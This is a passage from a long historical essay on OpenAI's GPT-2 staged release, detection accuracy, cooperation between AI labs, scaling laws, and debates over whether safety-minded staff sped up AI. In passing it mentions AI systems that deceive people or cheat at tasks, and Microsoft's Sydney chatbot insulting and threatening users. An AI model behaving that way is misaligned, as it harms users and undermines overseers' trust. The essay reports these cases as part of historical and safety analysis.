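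OpenAI's own detector was right about 95% of the time, in tests where half of the texts came from GPT-2. This sounds better than it is. Suppose that only 1% of the posts on a website come from a machine, and that the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. The share of flagged posts that really are machine-written is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16$$

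so five out of six accusations would be false. Solaiman and colleagues drew no strong conclusions about automatic detection, and recommended that websites also look at clues such as how quickly an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

### Was it hype?

Many machine-learning researchers disliked the announcement. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, publicly accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hindering reproducible science. Critics complained that OpenAI had gained publicity by making an ordinary advance sound sinister, and that outside researchers could not check its claims or study the model's faults without access to the model.

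Clark had been frank about the publicity on the podcast, comparing OpenAI to a company that builds a lawn mower, finds that it sometimes drips oil on the lawn, and tells the press about the leak first. He thought journalists felt that AI's dangers got too little coverage, and he hoped a concrete case would lead to a better discussion. So the critics were right that OpenAI had deliberately led its announcement with the danger. This would be hype if OpenAI didn't believe in the danger, but the months of monitoring suggest that it did.

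The publicity had a drawback that Clark did not mention. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that media attention to GPT-2 had led to the early talk of misuse on forums. OpenAI had drawn the attention of some people who might misuse the model by explaining why it was withholding it, though luckily they turned out to be incompetent.

The complaint about open science was stronger in February than in November. OpenAI eventually published all four versions, and it let its partners study the larger ones before release. But partners had to sign a legal agreement after extensive negotiation, so only a handful of institutions, all chosen by OpenAI, got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outside auditors in such arrangements may fear losing their access if they publish something unflattering, and suggests letting a neutral "staged release board" choose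 who gets early access.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar model called GROVER, argued that releasing large models helps people defend against them, because a model is good at detecting its own writing. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, since its best detector used RoBERTa, which cannot readily write text, and outperformed a detector based on a GPT-2 of the same size. But defenders still needed GPT-2's output, because detectors trained on text from the small versions did badly on text from the large ones. The samples OpenAI released in May partly met this need without giving anyone the model.

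Keeping GPT-2 secret was also becoming less effective. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, published their own copy of it, partly to show they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that withholding the last version was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce it.

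In November OpenAI reported useful applications, such as code-completion tools, and "minimal evidence" of planned misuse. It did not claim that staged release had prevented any harm, and nobody could know what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. If the full model was never very dangerous, the delay prevented little. But the downside was also small, since researchers who wanted the biggest version waited nine months, and in February OpenAI did not know how dangerous the model would be.

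The team was less pleased with the process. Weighing harms against benefits in advance had been difficult, and OpenAI had to negotiate a separate agreement with each partner. Before the announcement, it had not known whether other laboratories were about to publish something similar, and it was largely unable to find out how far others had got in copying GPT-2. The value of holding a model back depends on whether other laboratories do the same, so no laboratory could solve the problem alone.

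### Getting rivals to trust each other

Askell, Brundage and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had written about that difficulty in July 2019, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety even if every company would prefer that all of them spent more, which economists call a collective action problem.

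An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Two companies must each decide whether to test a new system thoroughly. Each cell gives company A's payoff, then company B's.

| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips testing | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping. The same is true of B, so both skip and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Even complete trust wouldn't help, because A would still rather have 4 than 3.

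Now suppose customers or courts punish a company that rushes, so skipping while the other tests is worth only 2. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 3*p* on average and skipping is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Testing is better whenever *p* is above one half. The choice now depends on trust, and two companies that expect each other to test both have reason to do so.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identified five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, less to gain by exploiting a careful rival, a larger benefit when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, and a larger shared loss when nobody does. The example contains the first two. They recommended that companies work together on safety research, open themselves to more oversight and reward high standards. They also wanted to correct the belief that a race was inevitable,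 since people who believe it have less reason to cooperate. The Charter's promise to help a safer rival fits their analysis, because a company that expects help from its competitor has less reason to hurry.

The theory is an old one from economics, and the paper's contribution was to apply it in detail to AI companies. The choice of topic came partly from the existential-risk community's long-standing fear of a race to develop AI. Askell told 80,000 Hours that there had been a lot of pessimism about AI development and that she was glad people were moving from describing problems to designing solutions.

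Cooperation of this kind requires companies to check one another's promises. In April 2020 Brundage, Shahar Avin and nearly sixty co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, about how a developer can prove what it claims about its systems. They examined ten mechanisms, three of which are easy to explain:

- Independent auditors could inspect a company's systems and records, as accountants inspect its finances, so that the public need not take its word and it need not publish its secrets.
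- Companies could pay outsiders who discover bias or safety problems in their systems, as software companies already pay people who report security holes.
- Developers could record precisely how much compute a project used, which would let others check claims about it. Amodei and Hernandez had been forced to guess, sometimes from little more than a count of chips.

Avin was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the same network was involved again. But the co-authors came from about thirty organisations, and much of the report is about privacy, bias and fairness, which concern many people who aren't interested in extinction risk.

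Brundage had explained on the podcast why he saw no conflict here. He called the distinction between short-term and long-term concerns about AI "super overblown", and admitted he had helped spread it in a guide he wrote for 80,000 Hours. He thought both kinds of concern raised the same questions about what to publish, what governments should do and how to avoid collective action problems, and probably involved the same companies and remedies, such as better connections between laboratories. He thought the distinction depended on the idea that AI would be unimportant until it suddenly became overwhelming, and he saw growing evidence that progress would be gradual.

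Brundage's argument is very different from Alexander's hard takeoff scenario. It also suited a policy team that had to work with people who had never heard of effective altruism, though that is no reason to doubt that he meant it. His argument works best for institutions such as auditing, but a laboratory with a limited budget must still choose between studying biased text today and studying how to supervise a superhuman system later.

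### Influences from outside effective altruism

The policy team's clearest precedent came from computer security, where someone who finds a dangerous flaw in a program normally tells the developer first and publishes once the developer has had a chance to fix it. Brundage and colleagues cited this custom in 2018 as a reason to consider delaying publication of some AI research. They also took red teaming from computer security.

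The comparison with software flaws is imperfect because the delay in disclosing a flaw ends when the developer fixes it. The public's willingness to believe fake news stories has no such fix, so OpenAI had to decide for itself when people had had enough time to adapt.

Clark brought his own interests. He called himself a translator and spent perhaps half his time explaining AI to policymakers. He told 80,000 Hours that the biggest recent change in AI policy was that people in the field had realised their work was political. Google staff had objected to the use of AI in drones, Amazon and Microsoft employees had objected to facial recognition, and an American senator had proposed a law against deceptive synthetic images. These events gave OpenAI ample reason to think about misuse before publishing a model that could write fake news.

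Amodei was warier of publicity, at least early on. To Vima describes a conversation in early 2016 at the house he shared with Holden Karnofsky, in which Brockman argued that AI developers needed to tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted the wisdom of broadcasting the most optimistic views of AI's progress, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. On this evidence, OpenAI's very public announcement of GPT-2 owed more to Clark and Brockman's outlook than to that of the two people with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy.

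Commercial motives are harder to assess because OpenAI often had both commercial and safety reasons for the same decision. It set up its profit-making company in March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, and a company that wants to sell access to a model has a reason not to give it away. But OpenAI eventually gave GPT-2 away, so that model is a poor example of this.

In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3 as its first commercial product, keeping the model itself and giving customers access over the internet. The malicious-use report had suggested this kind of "central access" as a safeguard. It allowed OpenAI to cut off anyone who abused the system, and also to charge for its use. Seven months earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had named an easy public interface for producing text at scale as a substantial threat, because it would help people without the skills to run a model themselves. OpenAI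 responded by controlling who used the interface. The safety argument and the business plan both favoured this, and the decision alone does not show which mattered more.

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training compute out of its 2023 technical report on the model, and acknowledged that it did so for competitive as well as safety reasons. *AI and compute* had depended on other developers publishing such details.

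### What survived to 2026

The idea behind staged release has lasted better than the procedure. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI's nervousness about GPT-2 was "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but that it led to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". Iterative deployment means releasing successively more capable systems and learning from how people use them. Both approaches reflect the hope that society can adapt one step at a time, but the GPT-2 team always intended to consider publishing the model itself, whereas customers of a deployed product normally only get to use it.

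Altman's verdict on the GPT-2 worry is correct if it means that no disaster followed. It is less fair to the people who made the decision, because they could not know the outcome in advance. He also has a commercial interest in the lesson he draws, which is to release products.

Other researchers took up staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) includes it among the standard ways to publish a model, though its author, Irene Solaiman, was not neutral, because she had led the GPT-2 report. She also gave an example of a model leaking before its planned publication. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's computers before publishing the model, and someone leaked it 12 days later.

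The Charter, including the promise to stop competing, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure as a more conventional company, considers the promise and the rest of the Charter to have survived the restructuring, although the promise would have lapsed by default under an alternative arrangement.

But OpenAI now puts other principles first. Altman lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None includes a promise to help a rival. The closest is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This would apply to more situations than the 2018 clause, but it commits OpenAI to much less, because it does not specify when OpenAI must act or require it to stop competing.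 In June, OpenAI (2026) said the same five principles guide its public policy work.

The fifth principle, adaptability, lets OpenAI revise its positions as it learns more, provided it explains when and why. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets the list as partly a justification of OpenAI's business decisions and a reply to critics of its work for the Pentagon. The Charter was meant to bind OpenAI in advance, for when it would be most tempted to carry on regardless, while Altman's principles leave that decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

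## Did safety-minded staff speed up the building of larger models?

In June 2018 OpenAI's best language model, GPT-1, had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. Dario Amodei, who led the safety team, pushed harder than almost anyone for that growth, and other safety researchers did much of the work. Safety-minded staff clearly helped OpenAI build larger models, but we know much less about how long such models would have taken without them. Published guesses at the time saved range from a few days for one researcher's contribution to at most four years for everyone in AI safety combined.

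### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

According to Richard Ngo's August 2026 essay *What just happened?*, GPT-1 was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. They trained a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers had published in 2017, to predict the next word of a text.

The safety team was already interested in language. In mid-2017 Radford helped Paul Christiano build a prototype that applied human feedback to an older kind of language model, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. Christiano describes this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), his defence of his work on RLHF. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time and was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the best place to study alignment. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure for large language models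 while its colleagues were making GPT-2.

Amodei then began working with Radford. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), which contains *Gods and Demons*, that Radford collected a larger and more varied set of texts while Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models, ending with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The GPT-2 paper lists six authors, with Radford first, Amodei fifth and Sutskever last.

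Around 2018, Amodei set out the theory behind this, which he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, in a long document he never released. Ngo says the closest published equivalents are an essay on scaling by the blogger Gwern Branwen and "The Bitter Lesson" by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power keep beating methods built on human insight. Few people shared this view in 2018. Amodei was right that progress would be faster than almost anyone expected, though Ngo adds that Amodei also expected AGI to have arrived by now.

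GPT-3 was more distinctly Amodei's project. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, was building it a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and Amodei wanted to train one model on all of them at once. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a lot. According to Hao, many colleagues doubted this would work, and some argued that growing the models more gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman backed him. Sutskever wanted to test his own belief in scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. The GPT-3 paper lists 31 authors, beginning with Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who later helped found Anthropic, and ending with Radford, Sutskever and Amodei.

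### What the scaling laws predicted

Amodei could argue for such a large model partly because his colleagues had worked out roughly what it would achieve. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight co-authors, including Radford and Amodei, measured how a language model's mistakes shrink as it gets more parameters, text or computing power.

They measured mistakes by the loss, which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. For a model with $N$ parameters and as much text and training as it can use, they found

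$$L(N)\approx\left(\frac{8.8\times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

This is a power law, so multiplying $N$ by ten always cuts the loss by about 16%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's size. Converted to probabilities ($e^{-2.30}\approx 0.10$ and $e^{-1.60}\approx 0.20$), these losses mean that the larger model typically gives the right next piece of text a 20% chance instead of 10%.

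The returns on extra parameters were predictable, though a doubling may look like a poor return on 117 times as many. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A laboratory could therefore train small models cheaply, extrapolate from the results and decide whether a large one was worth the money. It could not use the formula to predict which new skills would come with a lower loss.

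Kaplan and his co-authors published a result that any competitor could use, and *What just happened?* credits it with alerting academic researchers to the possibility of AGI. Ngo originally also cited the paper as proof that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even work that directly sped up AI. One reader replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months. Another had heard from a "well-placed source" that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, admitting that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's seniority on the project. The second reader's story is hearsay, and Ngo still finds it odd that a paper would appear against its team leader's wishes, but the paper is now poor evidence that Amodei was careless about what he published.

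### Why people who feared AI wanted a stronger one

Amodei's first reason was that the safety team's methods needed better models. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Human feedback can't teach much to a model that can barely hold a conversation. Irving similarly recalls in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, that his team struggled to make language models follow instructions and then decided, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger."

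The safety staff were right that their methods needed stronger models, but they underestimated how much stronger. Christiano had expected debate and the splitting of questions into parts to start producing interesting results with one of GPT-3's middle-sized versions. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that he was wrong by about a factor of 100. He concluded that if most of the follow-up work was not going to succeed until models were much larger, the team could have waited for others to build them and spent the time on ideas that worked at a smaller scale.

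Part of the argument for being at the frontier was that a lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe. OpenAI had been worried enough about GPT-2 to hold it back, but Hao reports that Amodei still wanted to scale up as fast as possible and delay releasing the result while OpenAI did this safety work. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. The plan required OpenAI to hold back its best model, but OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, within weeks of publishing the paper.

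Amodei also thought of each model as practice. Nobody knew what AGI would look like, he told Hao, "so we look for things that aren't AGI" but pose some of the same difficulties. Christiano agrees with much of this. He expects the great majority of useful safety work to happen once systems are close enough to dangerous that they deceive people or cheat at their tasks, because researchers can then study real examples. He thinks the safety community took weak theoretical arguments too seriously, and that a group that avoided engineering for fear of making AI useful would be bad at putting its ideas into practice.

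Some staff at DeepMind made a different case for language models. The company mainly planned to train agents by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, and they argued that a system that learned from human text would be safer. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, still thinks so. In his reply to Ngo, he points out that today's systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and that AI could easily have developed without this advantage. Ngo doubts that the argument was sincere, because anyone who feared reinforcement learning should have been slow to add it to language models, yet safety researchers at three companies added it. This doesn't quite follow, because a person can reasonably think it safer to adjust a model that has already learned from human writing than to train an agent from scratch on rewards alone.

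### Using up the easy gains

The most elaborate defence of faster progress is about "overhang", a stock of unused resources that would let AI improve very suddenly once somebody used it. The idea goes back at least to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how abruptly AI might take off. Some people in AI safety later used it to argue for building larger models early.

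Suppose that one system seriously alarms society, and that a dangerous one would need eight times as much computing power. If laboratories are already buying every chip they can get, and the supply doubles each year, society has three years between the alarm and the danger. If they have held back and are using only a tenth of the available chips, they can build the dangerous system within a few months of the alarming one. Restraint would have delayed the alarming system, but it would also have cut the warning time from three years to a few months.

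The numbers here are invented, but Christiano makes the same kind of comparison. He would much prefer that training an AI system that transforms society cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a laboratory that starts from a lower level of spending can increase it faster. He also applies the argument to RLHF, saying that if researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated what AI could do and reacted more abruptly when they found out.

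The example's conclusion depends on the supply of chips doubling each year whatever the laboratories do. If their early successes attract so much investment that the supply doubles every six months, the three years of warning shrink to eighteen months, and the alarming system also arrives earlier. Ngo thinks something like this has happened. He cites figures showing that investment in AI accounted for 39% of America's real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on capital than the whole world invests in oil and natural gas production.

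Ngo also objects to how people used the argument. They tended to assume that something other than the ingredient of progress they were working on would limit the pace later. But other people in AI safety were speeding up the other ingredients, including algorithms, investment, public awareness and visas for foreign researchers. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limit is always whatever nobody in AI safety has yet found a reason to accelerate. He remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo says he was then shocked to learn that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

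Several readers defended the argument against him. They said its aim had always been to slow progress through the most dangerous stage, not to delay the arrival of advanced AI. This applies even if AI systems eventually improve their own software without new hardware, since they would do it more slowly with fewer chips. Another reader replied that this self-improvement now looks likely to come just as investment in hardware is growing fastest, so the attempt to use up the overhang was about as badly timed as possible. One of the more careful defenders granted that impressive AI systems attract money for chips, and that this could undermine the argument.

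The overhang argument is coherent, but it justified building GPT-3 early only if GPT-3 and its successors would not greatly increase the supply of chips, and they did. Predicting this in 2019 would have taken unusual foresight, but people who believed that scaling would work had more reason than most to expect investors to notice.

### The charge against the safety staff

Mallaby writes that the aggressive scaling favoured by Amodei, Irving and Christiano set off a destabilising race. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao similarly says that scaling laws, code generation and RLHF all began as AI safety projects, and that OpenAI combined them into the products that made it successful. Many of the staff who feared catastrophe came to feel that others had twisted their work into something that contradicted their values. They mostly blamed Altman, but Hao puts more of the blame on an assumption both sides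 shared, that AGI was coming whatever they did.

Ngo, who worked on safety at both DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the most detailed case. He says that apart from its stated purpose, the safety team's work on language models differed very little from what a far-sighted person who only wanted more powerful AI would have done. Each step had a safety rationale. Christiano's feedback experiments were supposed to lead to better methods of oversight, and Amodei's larger models were supposed to help those experiments. In 2021 John Schulman defended WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined that project, and a member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

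Ngo argues that people who often achieve the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power, and that the safety community was too polite, and too dependent on AI companies, to say so. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because judging that would take more large-scale prediction than he can do reliably. He thinks arguments about what would have happened otherwise are so flexible that an ambitious person can nearly always find one for taking the prestigious job. He includes himself, and writes that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

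The charge fits some safety-minded staff better than others. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo corrects Mallaby on this point in a note. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI while Irving supported it. He still faults Christiano for never criticising the company in public while he worked there, since people took his reputation as a reason to trust OpenAI's plans. This criticism is fair, but much less serious than the charge that he started the push for larger models.

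Irving has come closest to agreeing with part of the charge. Explaining why he had joined the British government's AI Security Institute, he wrote that technical safety work at AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing this work were often correct, but wrote, "I found them uneasy to live in day to day."

Marks gave the best answer on behalf of the people still doing this work, arguing that many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will also help to sell AI. Critics therefore can't condemn safety research just by showing that it had commercial effects. They also need to weigh what it achieved. Marks thinks that today's systems are capable of far more damage than they do, and that the way developers trained them is the main reason they don't do more. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably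 make the calculation Marks wants. If Ngo is right, showing that the safety staff did net harm is as hard as showing that they did good.

One reader told Ngo that Yudkowsky, a critic of AI companies, had liked the safety team's 2020 paper on summaries because the researchers had predicted that their method would fail if optimized too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence, and said it might move him slightly towards thinking that the work was a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

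The scale-up also brought money into safety research. Hao reports that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 made rogue AI seem more urgent, and that effective altruist funding for AI safety passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Some of the increase came from Sam Bankman-Fried's sudden wealth, so it was not all due to the larger models.

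### Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush of investment. If ChatGPT succeeded because of RLHF, the safety team's best-known invention did more than any other to speed up AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued this in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for two years without causing a comparable stir.

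Christiano disagreed. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was easy to use, OpenAI had designed it for conversation, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. The underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He believed OpenAI could have had much the same success with supervised learning, which means training the model to imitate good dialogues that people had written.

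Ngo finds this hard to reconcile with the results for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF and described in early 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which Christiano co-wrote, reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo takes the larger model to have had supervised training, which would make this a direct test of Christiano's claim. But that comparison is with plain GPT-3, which had no such training. The confusion may come from the paper's main chart, which compares all the other models with a supervised 175-billion-parameter model.

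The famous result therefore shows that a small model trained to follow instructions can be more pleasant to use than a huge one without that training, but not that RLHF was the only way to train such a model. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF improved on supervised training, so a weaker form of Ngo's point still holds. But their supervised models learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and a company without RLHF would probably have paid for many more. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI's safety team, told Ngo that the result was probably inflated because the model had learned the tastes of the labellers who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this with labellers who had produced no training data, and found that their preferences were similar.

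Something closer to a natural experiment came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and soon began insulting and threatening users. Habryka thought Sydney had been trained with the next best method after RLHF and was commercially hopeless as a result. If he was right, this would be strong evidence against Christiano's view, but he was relying on Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

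Habryka and Christiano also tried to estimate the harm. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this absurd until he learned that Habryka put the year's total at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase only 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most. He worried even more that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race.

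Christiano later made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent, or "a few days", which is consistent with 0.3% of four years being about four days. This is his assessment of himself, and nobody can check it. He thinks the best argument that safety staff did harm is that they helped to train the language models, not that they worked on RLHF.

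### Would someone else have built them?

Several companies were making their language models larger at the time.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 117 million |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 340 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| Autumn 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
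| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

Nvidia, Google and Microsoft all built models larger than GPT-2 within about a year. The size of the largest model from outside OpenAI grew fiftyfold between BERT and Turing-NLG, doubling roughly every three months. If that pace had continued, another company would have reached GPT-3's size around the end of 2020, about half a year after OpenAI.

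This is probably too short. Nvidia modelled Megatron-LM on GPT-2, so the trend already reflects some of OpenAI's influence, and each doubling costs more than the one before. Google had the researchers and the chips but lacked the will. Hao reports that after GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated large language models as one more research project.

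Hao concludes that only OpenAI, with its billionaire founders and Altman's talent for raising money, would have made such a bet. Ngo thinks she underrates how quickly computing gets cheaper. Many ordinary companies can afford a model a few years after 2020 that only one reckless company could afford that year. One of his readers estimated the safety community's total effect at two to four years at most.

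Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 is the clearest case of a safety researcher changing a rival's plans. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, recalls that its senior scientists thought an AI system would need some kind of body, at least a simulated one, to become generally intelligent. One team was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents could hunt and eat each other. The company paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. According to Mallaby, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, and he warned his new colleagues that they had to do better, though he could not tell them why. He also circulated a memo called "Language Is Enough". In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, a method that Demis Hassabis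 had expected to fail because it "seemed too easy".

GPT-3 would presumably have prompted DeepMind to build larger models by the summer of 2020 anyway, so Irving may have sped it up by only seven or eight months. But safety staff had helped to build GPT-3 too. Ngo's best point is that people at each company excused their work by saying that someone else would do it, when that person would most likely have been another safety researcher. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all developed chatbots in 2022, and people who worried about catastrophic risk were deeply involved in all three. Christiano replied that Schulman, who built ChatGPT with his team, wanted to make useful things and would have done something equally good without RLHF. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman also cared about safety.

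Internal company documents could show whether safety staff made the advance happen sooner or only affected which company made it first. If Google had approved a model of GPT-3's size before May 2020, with a budget and a schedule, Amodei's team mostly decided who came first. If Google planned nothing larger than T5, the team probably brought the date forward by a year or more. OpenAI's records matter just as much, because Amodei won an argument there against colleagues who wanted to scale up gradually. Their plan, if anyone wrote it down, is the best available description of what OpenAI would have done without him.

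## How much power did the group have, and why did much of it leave?

OpenAI built the very large model Dario Amodei had argued for, GPT-3, but announced that he was leaving seven months after publishing it. By then he was one of the two people who set OpenAI's research agenda. He and his allies had less say over how it raised money, which partners it took and what it sold, and several of their quarrels with Sam Altman were about these decisions.

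### Who decided what

Amodei led the safety team, became research director, and in 2019 asked for a promotion to vice president of research. Keach Hagey, who wrote the 2025 Altman biography *The Optimist*, describes Altman's response in the newspaper article that To Vima republished. In November 2019, Altman told the board that Amodei would report directly to him and get as much publicity as Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Altman also said that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on", which suggests that this had been a problem. OpenAI (2020) later called Amodei and Sutskever co-leaders in setting its research direction.

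Amodei and his sister had already shown they could win a dispute with a co-founder. Brockman wanted to join the work on language models, which Daniela Amodei led with Alec Radford, and she refused to let him. When Altman asked her whether there was any way to make it work, she offered to step down instead. Dario then told a staff meeting that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman either. Radford was mortified, but Altman and Brockman gave in.

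The siblings had less power outside research. The non-profit's board had the final say, and Holden Karnofsky had only one vote on it. Below the board, Altman was in charge. In 2017, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each of OpenAI's roughly 60 employees had contributed, and 10% to 20% of the staff then lost their jobs. Amodei found this needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei told Altman he would stay as long as Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman agreed. Amodei accepted Altman's leadership on that basis, but soon learned from Brockman that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

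All three men confirmed this arrangement to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, though Brockman called it informal. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that Farrow and Marantz's investigation of Altman drew on documents that Amodei and Sutskever had compiled. Much of what follows comes from private notes that Amodei kept for years while he worked at OpenAI. This makes them better evidence than memories, but they give only his side of each argument.

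### How many people shared their worries?

The safety team had only about six members in November 2018. OpenAI had employed about 60 people the year before and had since nearly doubled its spending. In 2022, after the split, the OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton estimated that 100 of his colleagues worked on making AI more capable, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy research, and that researchers made up about half the company. By his estimates, alignment and policy staff were 31% of the researchers but only about 16% of all employees. One critic put the number doing safety work closer to ten, because he or she counted projects such as WebGPT and InstructGPT as capabilities research.

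Hilton's impression was that only a minority of employees had joined mainly to reduce existential risk, although many more wanted to reduce risks of some kind or believed in the Charter's other principles. Michael Page, OpenAI's former policy and ethics advisor, made a similar remark on Twitter. Kerry Vaughan had asked whether it was wrong to presume that staff discussed existential risk fairly widely, given that worries about it seemed fundamental to OpenAI's creation. Page noted that he should add the necessary caveats, then replied "In short, correct", meaning that the presumption was wrong. A two-line exchange is weak evidence, but Page had worked there and had no obvious reason to play down his old colleagues' concern.

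Employees could expect AGI soon and still look forward to it, even at a laboratory whose founders had talked about the end of the world. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years. According to a former employee, even Sutskever at first considered catastrophe a legitimate but remote concern.

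The group's ideas reached the leadership. Brockman was a friend of Daniela's and often visited the house she shared with Dario and Karnofsky. Hagey writes that Brockman became interested in some of effective altruism's ideas through Karnofsky. He still became the Amodeis' main opponent inside the company.

### A company with capped profits

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The limit would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, and its leaders expected AGI to make it so.

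Amodei influenced the company's terms mainly through the Charter. He has said that he began drafting it in early 2018 and argued for its most radical clause, the promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI. Tech Brew likewise reports that his notes show him advocating this clause. The Charter also became part of the investors' contracts. Hilton later quoted the paperwork that all investors signed, which put OpenAI's mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make money and included a warning that the partnership "may never make a profit".

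It is less clear whether he wanted the company. He wrote of this period that "everything was a rotating set of schemes to raise money", which sounds like disgust. But he also wanted to train models that donations could not easily have paid for. Neither his nor Karnofsky's position on the final decision is public.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

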